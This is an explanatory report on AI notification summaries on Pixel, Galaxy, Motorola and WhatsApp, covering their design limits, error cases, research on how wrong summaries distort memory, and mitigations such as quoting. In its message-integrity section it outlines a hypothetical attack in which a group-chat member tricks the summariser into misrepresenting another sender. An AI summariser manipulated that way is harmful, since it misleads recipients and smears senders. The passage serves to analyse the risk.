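Google released notification summaries for its Pixel phones in November 2025, about a year after Apple released its own. Google's summaries cover only chats, skip short messages and are off by default. WhatsApp's summaries, which its owner Meta announced in June 2025, appear only when the user asks for them. These limits avoid some of the errors that embarrassed Apple, but also mean people see far fewer summaries.

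### What a Pixel summarises

The summaries work on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10, but not on the cheaper A-series models. Android Central's *How to set up and use Android AI notification summaries* suggests that the 9a has too little memory. The model runs on the phone, and Google promises on the settings screen that messages are "never sent to Google", according to 9to5Google's *Pixel AI Notification Summaries start rolling out*.

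Google's help page, *Use AI to manage your notifications*, lists Google Messages and WhatsApp among the messaging apps whose notifications the phone can summarize. The phone may not write a summary if the notification is short, mixes languages or contains only emoji. The screen also has to be off for a moment before the phone writes one. A sparkle icon marks each summary, and tapping or expanding it shows the full messages.

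Android Authority's *Android's upcoming notification summaries could avoid the pitfalls of Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported more specific limits in a test version of Android 16. The phone would summarise only notifications of 25 to 200 words, wait three minutes before summarising them, and stop after 50 summaries a day. The test version also excluded Gmail, which has its own summary cards. Android Authority's *Apple's most controversial AI feature is coming to Pixel phones* (2025) noted that it was unclear at launch whether Google had kept these numbers.

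A 25-word minimum would have stopped the phone from summarising "That hike almost killed me!", which has five words. The BBC's alert about Luigi Mangione wouldn't have qualified for a summary either, because it came from a news app.

### Three messages and their summaries

In Android Authority's *After two months with the Pixel 10's newest AI feature* (January 2026), reviewer Joe Maring reported that he hadn't noticed any invented details. He printed three messages in full beside their summaries so readers can compare the two.

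One was a 47-word text from his cat's vet. The summary was "Pet Vet Family Pet Care Center following up on Minnie's recent appointment." The model had copied these 12 words, in order, from a sentence in the message and dropped the rest, which invited questions and asked him to fill in a survey. Copying is a safe way to summarise, but this summary is slightly misleading because an owner waiting for test results might think they had arrived. The survey request showed that the message was routine.

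Another came from his boss, who wrote on Slack that 25–26 December and 1–2 January would be company-wide holidays, "so you don't need to request them". He added that for other days "normal rules (request in Bamboo) still apply". The summary listed the four days as company-wide holidays and ended with "request in Bamboo for other days."

This summary doesn't say that staff needn't request the four holidays, though most readers could infer it from "for other days". It also drops "normal rules still apply". The boss was saying that nothing had changed for other days, but the summary sounds more like an instruction to request some. Someone who already knows the company's rules will understand it, but a new employee might not realise that there are other rules to check.

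Maring's mother had texted him on Thanksgiving about an order from Biggby, a coffee chain. The summary kept the name on the order and "$40.26 plus $5 tip" but left out that she was sending him the money, so he could have thought he had to pay. It also left out her list of what to collect and her request to make sure the shop gave him everything. Maring called this one of his favourite examples. Apple's graders, who marked summaries partly on whether they captured what the user needed to do, might have marked this one down.

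The three summaries contain no unsupported details, but each omits something that could matter. A reviewer looking for invented facts is least likely to notice this kind of error.

### About ten summaries in two months

Maring complained that the summaries hardly ever appeared. He got hundreds of notifications a day but could probably count the summaries he had seen "on both hands", which is fewer than one for every thousand notifications.

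Ten good summaries on one person's phone don't establish an error rate. Even if the Pixel's summaries were poor as often as Apple's message summaries were in Apple's own tests, ten in a row would be good about 18% of the time. The review is evidence against a very high error rate, since if half of the summaries were wrong, ten in a row would be correct only about once in a thousand tries. Maring also used Apple's summaries and found Google's far better.

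Maring expected summaries of his Gmail, Walmart and Asana notifications but got none because Google designed the feature for messaging apps. The lack of a summary for his Telegram notification, which contained more than half a dozen messages, is harder to explain. The notification may have been too long if Google kept the upper limit of 200 words. Someone who checks their phone constantly may also never leave the screen off long enough to get a summary.

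9to5Google's *Google Pixel's notification summaries are better than the iPhone's*, a review written after one week, found most summaries accurate but reported some faults. When a podcast guest asked whether she needed to record her own audio or could use her Chromebook, the summary conveyed the question but lost her first-person voice, and the reviewer, Will Sattelberg, called the wording a "bit jumbled". He liked that other summaries kept the sender's "I". A summary of his fiancée's text about a pie in the oven still sounded like her, although it was only 23 characters shorter than the original.

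A friend who was messaging Sattelberg about a dinner also sent him a text meant for a co-worker. Sattelberg spotted the mistake at once in the original messages, but the summary combined the stray text with the dinner plans, which made the mistake harder to see. The model may not have changed any facts, but it still did harm by making the messages seem related, as Apple's model did when it joined unrelated emails with semicolons.

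### Samsung's timer and Motorola's button

Samsung introduced similar summaries with the Galaxy S26 in early 2026 as part of Notification highlights, a feature that also moves important alerts to the top. In its Australian guide, Samsung (2026) says the summaries cover only "conversational notifications". The supported apps include WhatsApp, Signal, Teams and Instagram. Samsung says the data for ranking alerts stays on the phone, but doesn't say the same about the data for summaries.

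Samsung's *Troubleshoot Notification highlights on your Galaxy phone* gives unusually specific conditions for when a summary appears. A notification with fewer than 200 characters may not get one. The phone waits three minutes after the last message in a one-to-one chat and nine minutes in a group chat, and every new message restarts the timer. The screen has to be off and the battery at least 30% charged.

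The nine-minute wait should improve accuracy because the model is more likely to receive the whole exchange, including any change of plan. In the invented chat about Saturday's dinner, a summary written before Tom's last reply could easily have misidentified Ruth as the sick one. But a busy group gets no summary until it has been quiet for nine minutes, and people are most likely to want one while the chat is still busy.

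Mishra (2026), in *I'm loving how simple One UI 8.5's AI notification summaries are*, noticed no summaries on his Galaxy for the first couple of days, then realised he had been reading them without recognising them as summaries. He meant this as praise, but it is a bad sign for accuracy, because a reader who mistakes a summary for the sender's own words has no reason to open the original.

Motorola had taken a different approach in 2024 with Catch Me Up, which writes bullet points about missed messages only when the user opens a menu and asks. Android Authority's *Hands-on with Motorola's Moto AI* (2024) found the summaries "pretty good", but the reviewer missed Apple's automatic ones and wanted email included. Android Central's *Motorola Moto AI* mentions a setting that clears notifications once the phone has summarised them. Clearing them removes a reminder to read the originals.

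### Summaries on request in WhatsApp

WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp introduces private AI message summaries to catch up on chats faster* describes a button that appears inside the app when unread messages pile up in a chat. The button reads "Summarize privately", and tapping it produces a few bullet points, according to Engadget's *AI-powered chat summaries are coming to WhatsApp*. Meta started with English chats in the United States. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) describes the summary as something to read "before reading the details in your unread messages", so Meta at least expects people to go on to the originals.

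The model runs on servers, which is awkward for an app that promises that only the people in a chat can read it. Meta (2025) explains how a system called Private Processing is meant to keep that promise:

1. The phone uses an anonymous credential to prove that the request comes from a real copy of WhatsApp.
2. Another company's relay passes the request on, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
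3. The phone checks the server's software against a log kept by a third party, and refuses to connect if the two don't match.
4. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that Meta doesn't have. A protected part of the server decrypts them, writes the summary, sends it back and keeps no copy.

A server can hold a much larger model than a phone can, and larger models tend to leave out fewer important facts when they summarise chats. But to protect privacy, Meta has the phone send only the messages that the user asked to have summarised. If the unread messages begin with "Gerald died again", the model doesn't get last month's messages, which show that Gerald is a robot vacuum cleaner.

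The same protection makes errors harder to count. Meta can't read the messages or the summaries, so it can't check a sample of real ones for mistakes. It would have to rely on test data or on what users choose to report. Google has the same difficulty if messages never leave the phone.

### How each choice affects errors

The table compares the four designs that have the most detailed public descriptions.

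| | Apple | Google Pixel | Samsung Galaxy | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the summary | The phone | The phone | The phone | The reader |
| Minimum length | Not specified | 25 words in a test version | About 200 characters | Not specified |
| Apps | Almost any, including email and news | Messaging apps | Messaging and social apps | WhatsApp |
| Where the model runs | On the phone | On the phone | Not specified | Protected servers |
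| Default setting | Apple Intelligence on; users choose types of app | Off | Off | Off |

Setting a minimum length for messages to be summarized probably does the most to prevent absurd errors in one-to-one chats. People read about four words a second, so shortening the 47-word text from the vet to 12 words saves roughly nine seconds. Replacing the five-word text about the hike with "attempted suicide" saved less than one second and lost the whole meaning. Cutting a word from a short text is also more likely to remove something important.

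Some messages meet one company's threshold but not the other's. The message about company holidays has 29 words, enough for the Pixel's reported minimum, but only 173 characters, so a Galaxy might have shown it in full. That would have been better, since the whole message takes about seven seconds to read.

Length doesn't prevent errors in summaries of group chats. The five messages about Saturday's dinner total 43 words and just over 200 characters, so they could pass both thresholds, and a model could still attribute Ruth's cancellation to Tom. Android Authority expected longer messages and group conversations to reduce mistakes by giving the model more context. That is plausible for one long text from one person, but in a group, more text usually also means more people for the model to confuse.

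Google and Samsung restrict summaries to chats, which rules out false headlines under a publisher's logo, the errors that caused Apple the most trouble. But messages did worse than emails or notifications in Apple's own tests, so the two companies gave up the kinds of text where mistakes are most public and kept the kind that is hardest to summarise. This protects their reputations more than it protects readers, though it is still a sensible choice because a summary saves the most reading in a busy group chat.

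Readers who request a summary know that a model wrote it, and in WhatsApp the original messages are in the same chat. But requesting it doesn't make the model more accurate, and someone who asks for a summary of 100 unread messages is probably hoping not to read them. A summary made on request also can't help anyone decide whether an alert is worth picking up the phone for, which was Apple's original purpose.

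Leaving the feature off by default limits errors mostly because fewer people use it. Infobae's *Cómo apagar los resúmenes de notificaciones con IA* (2026), a November guide to switching off the summaries on all three makers' phones, points out that Pixel owners who see them may not have chosen them, because someone else may have set up the phone. By that November, the Pixel feature worked in eight languages, up from two in the spring.

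### How researchers test message summaries for phones

By late November 2026, no summary from a Pixel, a Galaxy or WhatsApp seemed to have become as notorious as several of Apple's. They may be more accurate, or it may only be that fewer people see them. Google, Samsung and Meta describe their features in detail but do not give error rates.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested similar models for Chinese phones in *SmartBench*. They listed the AI features that Apple and five Chinese manufacturers offered and built a test with 20 tasks, including summarising messages. Most of the researchers work for vivo, one of those manufacturers. The team found no suitable public collection of phone notifications, so they wrote some examples, had Google's Gemini Pro generate more, and asked six specialists to screen them. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each model's summary out of 10 against a reference answer.

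Four models with three to four billion parameters, about the size of Apple's, scored between 7.29 and 8.08 on message summaries. A two-billion-parameter model scored 5.90. MiniCPM3 scored highest, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came first when the judge was Qwen-Max, also from Alibaba, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The test also partly answers whether compressing a model makes its summaries worse, a question Apple's documents leave open. Lu and colleagues compressed two of the models to 4 bits per weight and ran them on a vivo phone. Both kept about 98.5% of their score on message summaries, but only 69% and 65% on summaries of longer documents. Compression to 4 bits apparently does little damage when the text is short, but Apple's 2025 model uses 2 bits per weight.

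Like Apple's grades, these scores don't show how many summaries were false, and they depend on what the reference answers include. In one example, a person writes that their cat is shedding, asks for solutions, and adds that they have tried many types of cat food without success. The reference summary mentions the shedding and the request for help, but not the cat food. A model's summary that also left out the cat food would match the reference, but a friend who read only that summary might well recommend a new brand of food.

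## What a wrong summary does to the reader and the sender

Apple advises users to check important information, and they can tap a summary on the lock screen to read the full text. This protects them only if something prompts them to tap.

Readers are least likely to catch the errors that sound believable. The man whose iPhone reported his mother's "attempted suicide" had an obvious reason to read her text. But someone who sees "Tom has fever, can't make Saturday's dinner at 7" has almost no reason to check the original, even if Ruth actually cancelled.

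Opening messages at random to check their summaries doesn't help much. If ten of 100 summaries are wrong, a reader who opens 20 of the messages will find about two of the errors and lose about a fifth of the time the summaries saved. Opening all 100 would catch every error but save no time. Readers can do better only by guessing which summaries are wrong, and a believable error gives them no clue.

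A wrong summary of a personal message usually misleads the reader only until they open the conversation to reply. News alerts and routine emails rarely need a reply, so a wrong summary of one may be all the person ever reads.

### How often people check

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people tap a notification summary to read the original. The closest evidence is about web search. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research which found that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links that follow. Expanding a notification takes less effort than opening a web page, so people may check the original message more often than they click on search links. But a person glancing at a lock screen may only want to know whether to stop what they're doing, and if the summary seems to answer that, they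 can move on without reading the message.

PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening, health and scams using either a chatbot or an ordinary web search. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports that the chatbot users learned faster but could give fewer concrete facts afterwards. The headline of Dataconomy's *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* (2025) is stronger than these results justify. The experiments show that people learned less from the chatbot, but not that they would miss a mistake.

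### Whether labels help

Apple first responded to the BBC's complaints with a clearer label. A label could prompt people to read the original or make them believe the summary less, but the evidence on whether labels reduce belief is discouraging.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave people a misleading article written by AI. Across two experiments with 1,223 participants, the article influenced their reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A warning designed to lower trust in AI did lower it in general, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. A simple disclaimer had no effect either. In the second experiment, debunking the article's claims worked better.

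The original message shows the reader the specific mistake in a summary, which a general warning doesn't do. Apple is therefore right that the original is a good remedy, but people who see the label don't see the original unless they tap.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on an "implied truth effect", in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If the same effect occurs on iPhones, Apple's red warning in iOS 26, which covers only news summaries, may have made summaries of personal messages seem more credible.

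The same paper describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A lock screen also mixes human and AI text, so Apple's icon and italics may well make people a little more wary. In the experiments with the misleading article, though, people became more wary of AI but still believed the article.

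### An experiment on memory

In September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, published *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They used video clips, not messages, to test how a wrong summary affects people who have already seen the original.

The two 25-second clips, made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, showed a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. They were nearly identical, except that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. They asked for at least 300 words and no invented facts.

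Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central. Sixty percent of the summaries added things that weren't in the video. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports that all of Gemini's summaries contained a critical inaccuracy, compared with 30% of ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT invented things more often.

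These figures can't be applied to notification summaries. The models had 300 words available, so a lack of space doesn't explain why they left out the collision. They had to interpret video, and such systems often process only a sample of still frames, so they may have missed the impact. A model that summarises a text message, by contrast, receives every word of it.

The memory experiment is more relevant. After excluding three people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed answers from 328 participants, in four steps:

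1. Each participant watched one of the clips.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of 21 sentences, one sentence per page. Half read an accurate version, and half read one that named the wrong road sign.
3. Some were told that an AI had written the summary, and others that a professional transcriber had. ChatGPT had in fact written the text, and the researchers had edited the wrong sign into it.
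4. They answered 12 questions from their memory of the video, each with two possible answers. One asked which sign the car had approached.

Among participants who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one. Almost all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether it was day or night in the video, so they hadn't forgotten the whole thing.

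TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* concludes that more than half of the sample ended up with a false memory, which overstates the result. About 55% of the misled group chose the wrong sign, but so did 16% of the people who had read an accurate summary. The gap of 39 percentage points is a better measure of the effect, and part of it may come from accurate summaries reminding people of a sign they had forgotten. Some of the misled participants may never have noticed the sign, in which case the summary filled a gap in their memory rather than replacing something they remembered.

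Believing that an AI had written the text made little difference to misled readers. Of those who believed it, 46.3% answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person had written it. If the groups were of equal size, each had only about 80 people, so chance could shift the difference by about 15 points either way. A label may therefore help somewhat, but the result makes it unlikely that one would have prevented most of the damage.

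As Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* points out, the study doesn't show that AI creates a new weakness in human memory. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can change what witnesses report. Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues used the same two road signs in 1978 and found that misleading information had a larger effect just before the test than right after the event. In the new experiment, people read the summary and then took the test, so the effect might have been smaller if they had read it right after the video.

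### From road signs to messages

Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* compares people who read AI summaries of their email to the volunteers in this experiment, and mentions Apple's false summary about Luigi Mangione as an example. The comparison holds only for people who have already read the email. Most readers of notification summaries are in a different position:

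| | Memory experiment | Typical notification summary |
|---|---|---|
| What people see first | The event | The summary |
| Length of the summary | 21 sentences | One short line |
| How people read it | One sentence per page | At a glance |
| Chance to check | None during the test | The original is a tap away |

Someone who sees a wrong summary before reading the message learns something false. They have no memory of the message that the summary could distort or that could contradict the summary. Opening the message later will probably correct the mistake, but the experiment didn't test people who saw the summary first.

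A wrong summary may change how someone remembers messages they have already read. Suppose someone reads on Monday that a meeting has moved to 3 pm. On Wednesday they reopen the thread, and the summary card that Gmail shows above long threads gives the time as 2 pm. They may now remember 2 pm, and feel no need to scroll down because they think they already know what the emails said.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Both were text, which makes the study closer to messages in that respect. False details in the report significantly impaired people's memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it.

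The study also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the police officer's body camera footage. The paper calls them "largely effective". A 2026 conference abstract by the same team, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, more cautiously describes the protection as "partial".

This supports part of Apple's defence, since checking the source seems to help. But the researchers made checking part of the experiment, whereas a phone's owner has to decide to do it, dozens of times a day, for messages that mostly don't matter. Looking for errors in every summary would take longer than reading most of the messages.

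### The sender can't see the mistake

A wrong summary also misrepresents the person who wrote the message. It appears under their name, where the notification used to show their own words, and they don't see it.

Suppose Priya texts a friend, "Honestly no rush with the money, pay me whenever suits you. Hope your mum's on the mend!" The phone summarises this as "Wants her money; asks about your mum." The friend feels pressed, transfers the money at once and writes "Done." Priya now thinks her friend is being short with her. Either of them could clear this up by asking, but neither knows there has been a misunderstanding.

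Priya can't know in advance whether her friend's phone will summarise her text, and she can't preview the summary or switch it off. Her only clue that the summary was wrong is an odd reply, which she often won't get.

In a group chat, each phone can generate its own summary from the messages its owner hasn't read, so Ruth's cancellation might appear correctly on one phone, under Tom's name on another and not at all on a third. If Ruth suspects a mistake, she can message the group again, but the other members' phones may summarise that message too.

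Publishers had no control either, but readers sent them screenshots and Apple eventually answered their complaints. A friend who believes a wrong summary has no reason to send Priya a screenshot.

### Whether a wrong summary breaches message integrity

Some computer scientists have asked whether a wrong summary breaks a promise messaging apps make about security. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, mainly to keep messages confidential. The sender's device scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI features running entirely on the user's device are compatible with confidentiality, because no outsider receives the text.

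Encrypted apps are usually also designed to provide integrity, meaning that nobody can alter a message on its way without detection. In a typical system, the sender's device uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and sends the two together. The recipient's device checks the code, and if even one letter of the message has changed, the app rejects it.

Knodel and colleagues argue that an incorrect summary could count as a breach of integrity, because it shows the recipient an inaccurate version of what the sender wrote. Someone who relies on it may be misled just as they would be if an attacker had altered the message in transit.

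The paper also gives the main objection, which is that the original is still in the chat history, so a recipient can detect the error by reading it. A breach of confidentiality is worse in this respect, because nobody can make an outsider forget a message. The paper leaves the question open and suggests the answer may depend on what people expect integrity to mean.

The objection is correct under the narrow technical definition, because the message arrives unaltered, the code matches, and the phone shortens the text only afterwards. It would also be odd to apply that standard to summaries, since even a perfect summary isn't identical to the message. A summary needs to be faithful to the message, and no calculation can establish this in the way a matching code establishes that two texts are the same.

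Encryption software checks every message automatically and rejects an altered one before anyone reads it. AI summaries have no such check, so recipients have to catch errors themselves, after reading the wrong version, and they will only look if something makes them suspicious. An error that people could detect but usually don't will often have the same effect as one they can't detect.

Integrity also matters because someone could cause an error on purpose. Knodel and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in a group chat where Bob and Eve write messages while Alice is away. If Eve can trick the summariser into misrepresenting Bob, Alice may get angry with him over something he never wrote. Eve doesn't have to break the encryption because she is a member of the group. Her messages stay in the chat, so Alice could discover the trick by reading the whole conversation.

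### Quoting instead of rewriting

A phone could avoid many of these errors by quoting. The model would choose the most important passage, and the phone would display it word for word, with dots where it cut something. For Priya's text, the phone might show "…no rush with the money, pay me whenever suits you…", so the words under her name would be her own.

An ordinary program can check a quotation by searching for it in the message. If the quotation isn't there, the phone shows the beginning of the message instead. This brings back something like the automatic check that encryption provides, at least for the words on the screen.

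The quotation has to be one unbroken passage, because Apple's summariser produced the false headline "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" by skipping words. An unbroken quotation, "supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid", would have been true.

Even an unbroken quotation can mislead. A model could pick "Dad is dying" from "I don't think Dad is dying, but please call". Requiring it to quote whole sentences would prevent this but would make notifications longer. The model could still quote a friendly greeting and leave out the news that follows, which is the old preview's main fault.

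Quoting messages instead of summarizing them works least well for a stack of 50, because one sentence may not cover them all. People who liked the flat summary of a breakup text would also lose the emotional distance it gave them. For one message from one person, these drawbacks seem small.

### Names and links to the source

When a phone rewrites several people's messages, it can put the sender's name beside each claim. This helps readers only if the name and the claim belong together. A wrong match can be worse for the person named than a summary with no names, because "Ruth: ill, can't come" looks like something Ruth wrote, while "Someone is ill and can't come" is only vague. Names are safest beside quotations, since ordinary software can confirm who sent a message and what it says.

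Each claim in a summary could also link to the message it came from. Reading all five messages about Saturday's dinner takes about 11 seconds. A link from "can't make Saturday" to Ruth's ten-word message would cut this to about three seconds and show that Tom hadn't written it. In a chat with 100 unread messages, the link would save far more time.

A link makes a summary easier to check but doesn't give anyone a reason to check it. It would help people who are about to act on the summary, for example by cancelling a restaurant booking or transferring money. A believable error about something minor would still go unnoticed. No experiment seems to have tested links, names or quotations in notifications.

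### Leaving sensitive messages alone

Sim told The National that her team's results should provide more guidance on when to avoid AI summaries (*AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says*, 2026). The obvious notifications to leave unsummarized are those for messages about death, illness, violence, money and relationships, where a mistake does the most harm.

Sensitive messages are hard to recognise. Apple's leaked prompt for messages already excluded self-harm, but the summary about the hike appeared anyway. A model that misreads a message can also misjudge whether it is sensitive. A crude list of words such as "hospital", "died" and "police" would be more dependable because it doesn't rely on interpreting the message. It would often flag harmless messages, but the phone would then show the original, which would take the reader only a few more seconds to read. Missing a sensitive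 message can do much more harm, so the list should be long.

A list of alarming words can't catch every serious message. "Can you come home?" contains no alarming word and may be the most serious message someone gets all year. But it is only four words long, so a minimum message length for summarizing would protect it.

Declining to summarise some messages might have a side effect similar to that of warnings. If people learn that the phone doesn't summarise serious messages, they may assume that any message it does summarise is trivial, and check the original even less often.

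None of this gives senders a say. A messaging app could let them mark a message as not to be summarized, as some apps already let them decide when a message disappears. Marketing companies would presumably mark everything, so the app might accept the request only from people in the recipient's contacts. Priya probably wouldn't think to mark a text about money, but someone writing to say that a relative has died might.
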